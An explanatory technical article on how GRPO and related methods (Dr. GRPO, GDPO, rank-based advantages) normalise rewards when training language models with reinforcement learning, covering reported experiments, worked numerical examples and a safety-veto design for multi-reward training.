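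Developers subtracted baselines of this kind before GRPO became popular. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew several responses to each prompt from the starting model and subtracted their mean score from the reward during PPO. Against ordinary PPO, this method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 18 percentage points on harmlessness, 23 on helpfulness, 28 on summaries and 6 on a separate safety dataset, as judged by GPT-4, with human votes used where GPT-4 was undecided.

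Shen and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the baseline penalising prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. But their theorem is about the average size of the reward. Subtracting a baseline that is fixed for each prompt can't change the expected update, so the gain more likely came from less noisy training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found no gain from centring alone in their PPO experiments, which suggests the benefit depends on how well the value function already accounts for the offset.

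### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the training objective. Developers usually add GRPO's KL penalty as a separate term, which the division doesn't rescale, so dividing by a prompt's standard deviation σ multiplies the effective β for that prompt by σ. If β is 0.05, the effective β is 0.1 for a prompt with σ = 2 and 0.0005 for one with σ = 0.01. The policy can therefore move furthest per point of reward on the prompts where the scores differ least. σ also tends to shrink as the policy concentrates on fewer responses, so the effective penalty weakens when the policy has already moved a long way.

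Dividing by the standard deviation cancels differences in scale caused by labellers being more consistent on some prompts than on others. But it also discards real differences in how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose people prefer one response 51% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another. The reward gaps are 0.04 and 4.6, but if each pair is normalised as its own group, both get advantages of −1 and 1.

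A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so nearly every group has full-size advantages, even if the differences in score are only noise. A checker that marks answers right or wrong can give every answer in a group the same mark, in which case every advantage is zero. Using the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and draws others.

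This difference can change the balance between two sources of reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run at the company Gnani.AI in which a judge model scored 70% of the prompts and a checker scored the other 30%. The system discarded 35% to 49% of the checker's groups because all the marks in each group were equal, but it discarded none of the judge's. The policy therefore trained on a mixture of roughly 80% judge-scored and 20% checker-scored prompts. The team stopped the run after thirty steps.

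A simple protection against noise is to put a floor under the standard deviation. In one experimental model, Raj and colleagues never divided by less than 0.05. For scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, this cuts the advantages to about a fifth of their size. However, the floor's effect depends on the unit of the scores. If the scores were ten times larger, their standard deviation would exceed the floor and the advantages would be full-sized again.

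### Dr. GRPO and the case for dividing

The best-known criticism of dividing by the standard deviation comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. When a checker marks the answers, the standard deviation is smallest for questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so dividing by it gives those questions extra weight. They call this a difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. It also stops dividing each response's loss by its length, a step that penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

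Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under Dr. GRPO, responses stopped growing once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence about the length correction but weak evidence about the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions together.

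Bay and Yearick prove that a group's total update is proportional to σ when GRPO divides by σ, and to σ² when it doesn't. The other factor, which the table holds constant, is the difference between the average directions in the network's weights that favour correct and wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, overstates the difficulty bias when it describes GRPO as responding most strongly to prompts that are almost decided and barely at all to contested ones. That is true of the advantage of a single rare answer, but not of the group's total update.

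| Correct answers out of 8 | σ | Advantage of a correct answer | Group's update, with division | Group's update, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 | 0 |

The evenly split group has the largest update with or without the division. The division only lowers the ratio of its update to that of the group with one correct answer, from 2.3 to 1.5.

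With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p, while GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Under GRPO's objective, raising a prompt's success rate by one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much at 5% as at 50%. Whether this weighting is a bias depends on what the developer wants. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

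Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the spread of a prompt's rewards as a way to train faster. They connect this spread to the curvature of the training objective, so the division adapts the step size to each prompt. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. The theory predicts a gain only when prompts differ enough from each other, and with seven-billion-parameter models they found no statistically significant difference between the ways of normalising. Their result is compatible with the criticism, since a method can converge faster towards a somewhat different objective.

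Most of this argument assumes right-or-wrong rewards, where a small spread means the question is easy or hard. With finer-grained rewards, a small spread may mean only that the responses are about equally good. For this reason, Raj and colleagues did not divide by the spread when they trained a judge to compare pairs of responses. The judge earned 4 points for picking the better response and lost up to a few points for poorly calibrated scores. In 78% of groups, all its attempts picked the same response, so their rewards differed only in the calibration penalty.

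Suppose one group has two attempts that both pick the correct response and earn 3.9 and 3.8. In another group, one attempt picks correctly and earns 3.9, while the other picks wrongly and earns −0.1. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation would give both groups advantages of 1 and −1. Subtracting the mean alone gives 0.05 and −0.05 in the first group and 2 and −2 in the second, so the judge learns mainly from its mistakes about which response is better. The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, against 87.3% for a much larger model, but the report doesn't compare it with a judge trained with the division. The company's released language model, which learned mostly from checkable tasks, was trained with the division.

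### The same pair in different groups

In DPO, how strongly the loss favours one response over another depends only on the prompt and those two responses. Gaikwad (2025) proves in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* that this isn't true of GRPO. Suppose responses a and b score 1.0 and 0.6. In a group containing only these two, their advantages are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. Adding responses that score 0.3 and −0.2 raises the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.44, which reduces the difference to 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation and gets 0.89.) No function that assigns each response a fixed reward could produce both differences, so GRPO isn't a rewritten form of DPO.

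Gaikwad puts the leave-one-out method in the same category, but it depends much less on the group. Because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the other responses affect the difference between a and b only through their number, which developers normally keep fixed. The difference is 0.8 in the group of two and 0.53 in the group of four.

The division makes GRPO sensitive to outliers. If the two extra responses score 0.3 and −10, perhaps because the second broke off mid-sentence, the normalised difference between a and b falls to 0.09. The policy then learns to avoid broken responses but learns almost nothing about which of the good ones is better.

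*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −1 for the worst response in the group to 1 for the best. An extremely low score then gets −1, the same as any other lowest score. Ranks discard even more information than GRPO does, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the ranks unchanged.

Song and colleagues were mainly concerned with ties. If seven of eight responses earn 0 and one earns 1, the usual formula gives each of the seven an advantage of −0.38, although nothing is wrong with them. Ranking only reduces this penalty, although Song and colleagues present it as a way to avoid it. The seven tied responses share the middle of the bottom seven places, which gives each an advantage of −0.14.

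### Adding several rewards before or after normalising

Developers who train with several rewards usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that this hides differences the policy should learn from. (The first author is not the Liu who wrote Dr. GRPO.) Suppose each group has two responses, and one reward gives 1 point for a correct answer while another gives 1 point for a short one.

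| First response | Second response | Totals | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | Correct and long | 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| Wrong and long | Correct and short | 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
| Wrong and short | Correct and short | 1 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

With the usual order, a response that is better in both ways gets the same advantage as a response that is better in only one. GDPO reverses the order:

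1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each response, with a weight on each reward if some matter more.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

If the first two groups in the table form a batch, the third step changes the advantages to −0.63 and 0.63 in the first group and −1.26 and 1.26 in the second. The sums in every group already average zero, so this step only divides them all by the same number. This stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and some of NVIDIA's training runs failed without it.

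The first step removes each reward's offset and scale, so a hurried team of labellers would no longer change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

GDPO doesn't recover every difference between responses that is lost when rewards are added before normalising. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses whose first reward is 1, 1 and 0 and whose second is 0, 0 and 1. All three totals are 1, so ordinary GRPO gives every response zero advantage. Under GDPO, the normalised values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so they also cancel unless the weights differ. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in this example, but that is true only with unequal weights.

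### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required format. The table shows results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
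| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row is the strongest evidence in these experiments for dividing by a standard deviation. The difference in units probably explains this result. When responses in a group have equally correct calls and differ only in format, their totals differ by at most 1, compared with up to 6 when the calls differ, so format has little influence on the policy without the division. Ordinary GRPO enlarges these small differences, and GDPO makes format count fully even in groups where the calls also differ. With a three-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 40.9% to 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% to 81.6% for format.

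The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. The next table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
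| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the models' responses much shorter but less accurate, with a smaller loss of accuracy under GDPO. GDPO also kept more responses within the length limit on the four other mathematics tests. It was more accurate on all four with the smallest model, but with the two larger models neither method had a clear advantage, and every difference in accuracy was below one point.

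Results on coding were similar. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rate on four benchmarks was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward added for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

### Equal spreads as a choice of weights

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used GDPO at Apple to train image-captioning models with rewards for accuracy, coverage and quality of language. They prove that if developers add the rewards before normalising them, a response's advantage depends on its own rewards only through their total. They treat this as a defect, but a weighted sum is meant to work this way. If a developer values a point of accuracy the same as a point of coverage, two captions with the same total should get the same advantage.

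Within any one group, GDPO also ranks responses by a weighted sum. If σ_k is the standard deviation of reward k in the group, each response's advantage is

w₁·r₁/σ₁ + w₂·r₂/σ₂ + … + a constant for the group

before the batch step. GDPO has therefore changed the weights from w_k to w_k/σ_k, which differ from prompt to prompt and depend on which responses the policy happened to write.

These weights can give a short wrong answer a higher advantage than a long correct one. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are short and half are correct. Being short then adds 4.1 points of advantage, while being correct adds only 2. If the one long response is correct, its advantage is −2.9, while a short wrong answer gets −0.7. Adding the rewards before normalising would have given both the same advantage.

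Scores from reward models make this worse because they hardly ever tie. Suppose a harmless question gets two answers, with helpfulness scores of 2 and 0 and harmlessness scores of 1.00 and 1.02. The first answer is far more helpful, and the difference in harmlessness is almost certainly noise. GDPO gives the first answer 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, which cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. A floor under each standard deviation would prevent this, but setting one requires judging how large a difference matters in each reward's own units.

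Explicit weights don't fully solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues still had to choose a weight for each normalised reward. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 in the mathematics experiments, the number of responses that were too long barely changed. The model didn't clearly start to write longer answers until the weight was 0.25, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness.

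Giving the reward for brevity only to correct answers worked better, as the gated reward did for Li and colleagues. With this change, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO reached 57.7% on AIME, above its starting accuracy, with 12.3% of responses over the length limit. GRPO with the same rewards reached 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. Changing the weight of the brevity reward also had the expected effect on length once the reward was conditional.

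### When safety is one vote among several

In a group of two responses, GDPO with equal weights is a majority vote, because each reward adds 1 to the response it scores higher and subtracts 1 from the other. If the rewards are for helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness, an unsafe answer to a dangerous request beats a refusal whenever it scores higher on the first two, however harmful it is. If the raw rewards were summed instead, a very low harmlessness score could outweigh the other two. Raising the weight on harmlessness helps, but any rewards added later could also favour the unsafe answer.

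Song and colleagues handled safety separately from the other rewards when they trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Three rewards applied to the whole conversation, and two measured after each turn whether the patient had become less distressed or less resistant. A separate judge decided whether the conversation contained a serious safety violation, such as permitting something dangerous. If it did, they replaced the conversation's other advantages with a fixed negative advantage, −λ, on every turn.

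| Method | Quality of care, from 0 to 1 | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| GDPO with ranks and rewards for each turn | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| GDPO with all three changes | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety. On its own, it slightly lowered the quality of care. The other changes raised quality but had little effect on violations. Song and colleagues state that a conversation with a violation always gets a lower advantage than any safe one in its group. This is true only if λ is greater than 5, because a safe conversation that ranks last on all five rewards gets −5.

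The veto works because the judge's answer about a response doesn't depend on the other responses in the group, whereas a normalised score does. If every response to a dangerous request is harmful, a normalised safety score still gives the least harmful one a positive advantage, and the policy learns to write more like it. With the veto, all of them get −λ.
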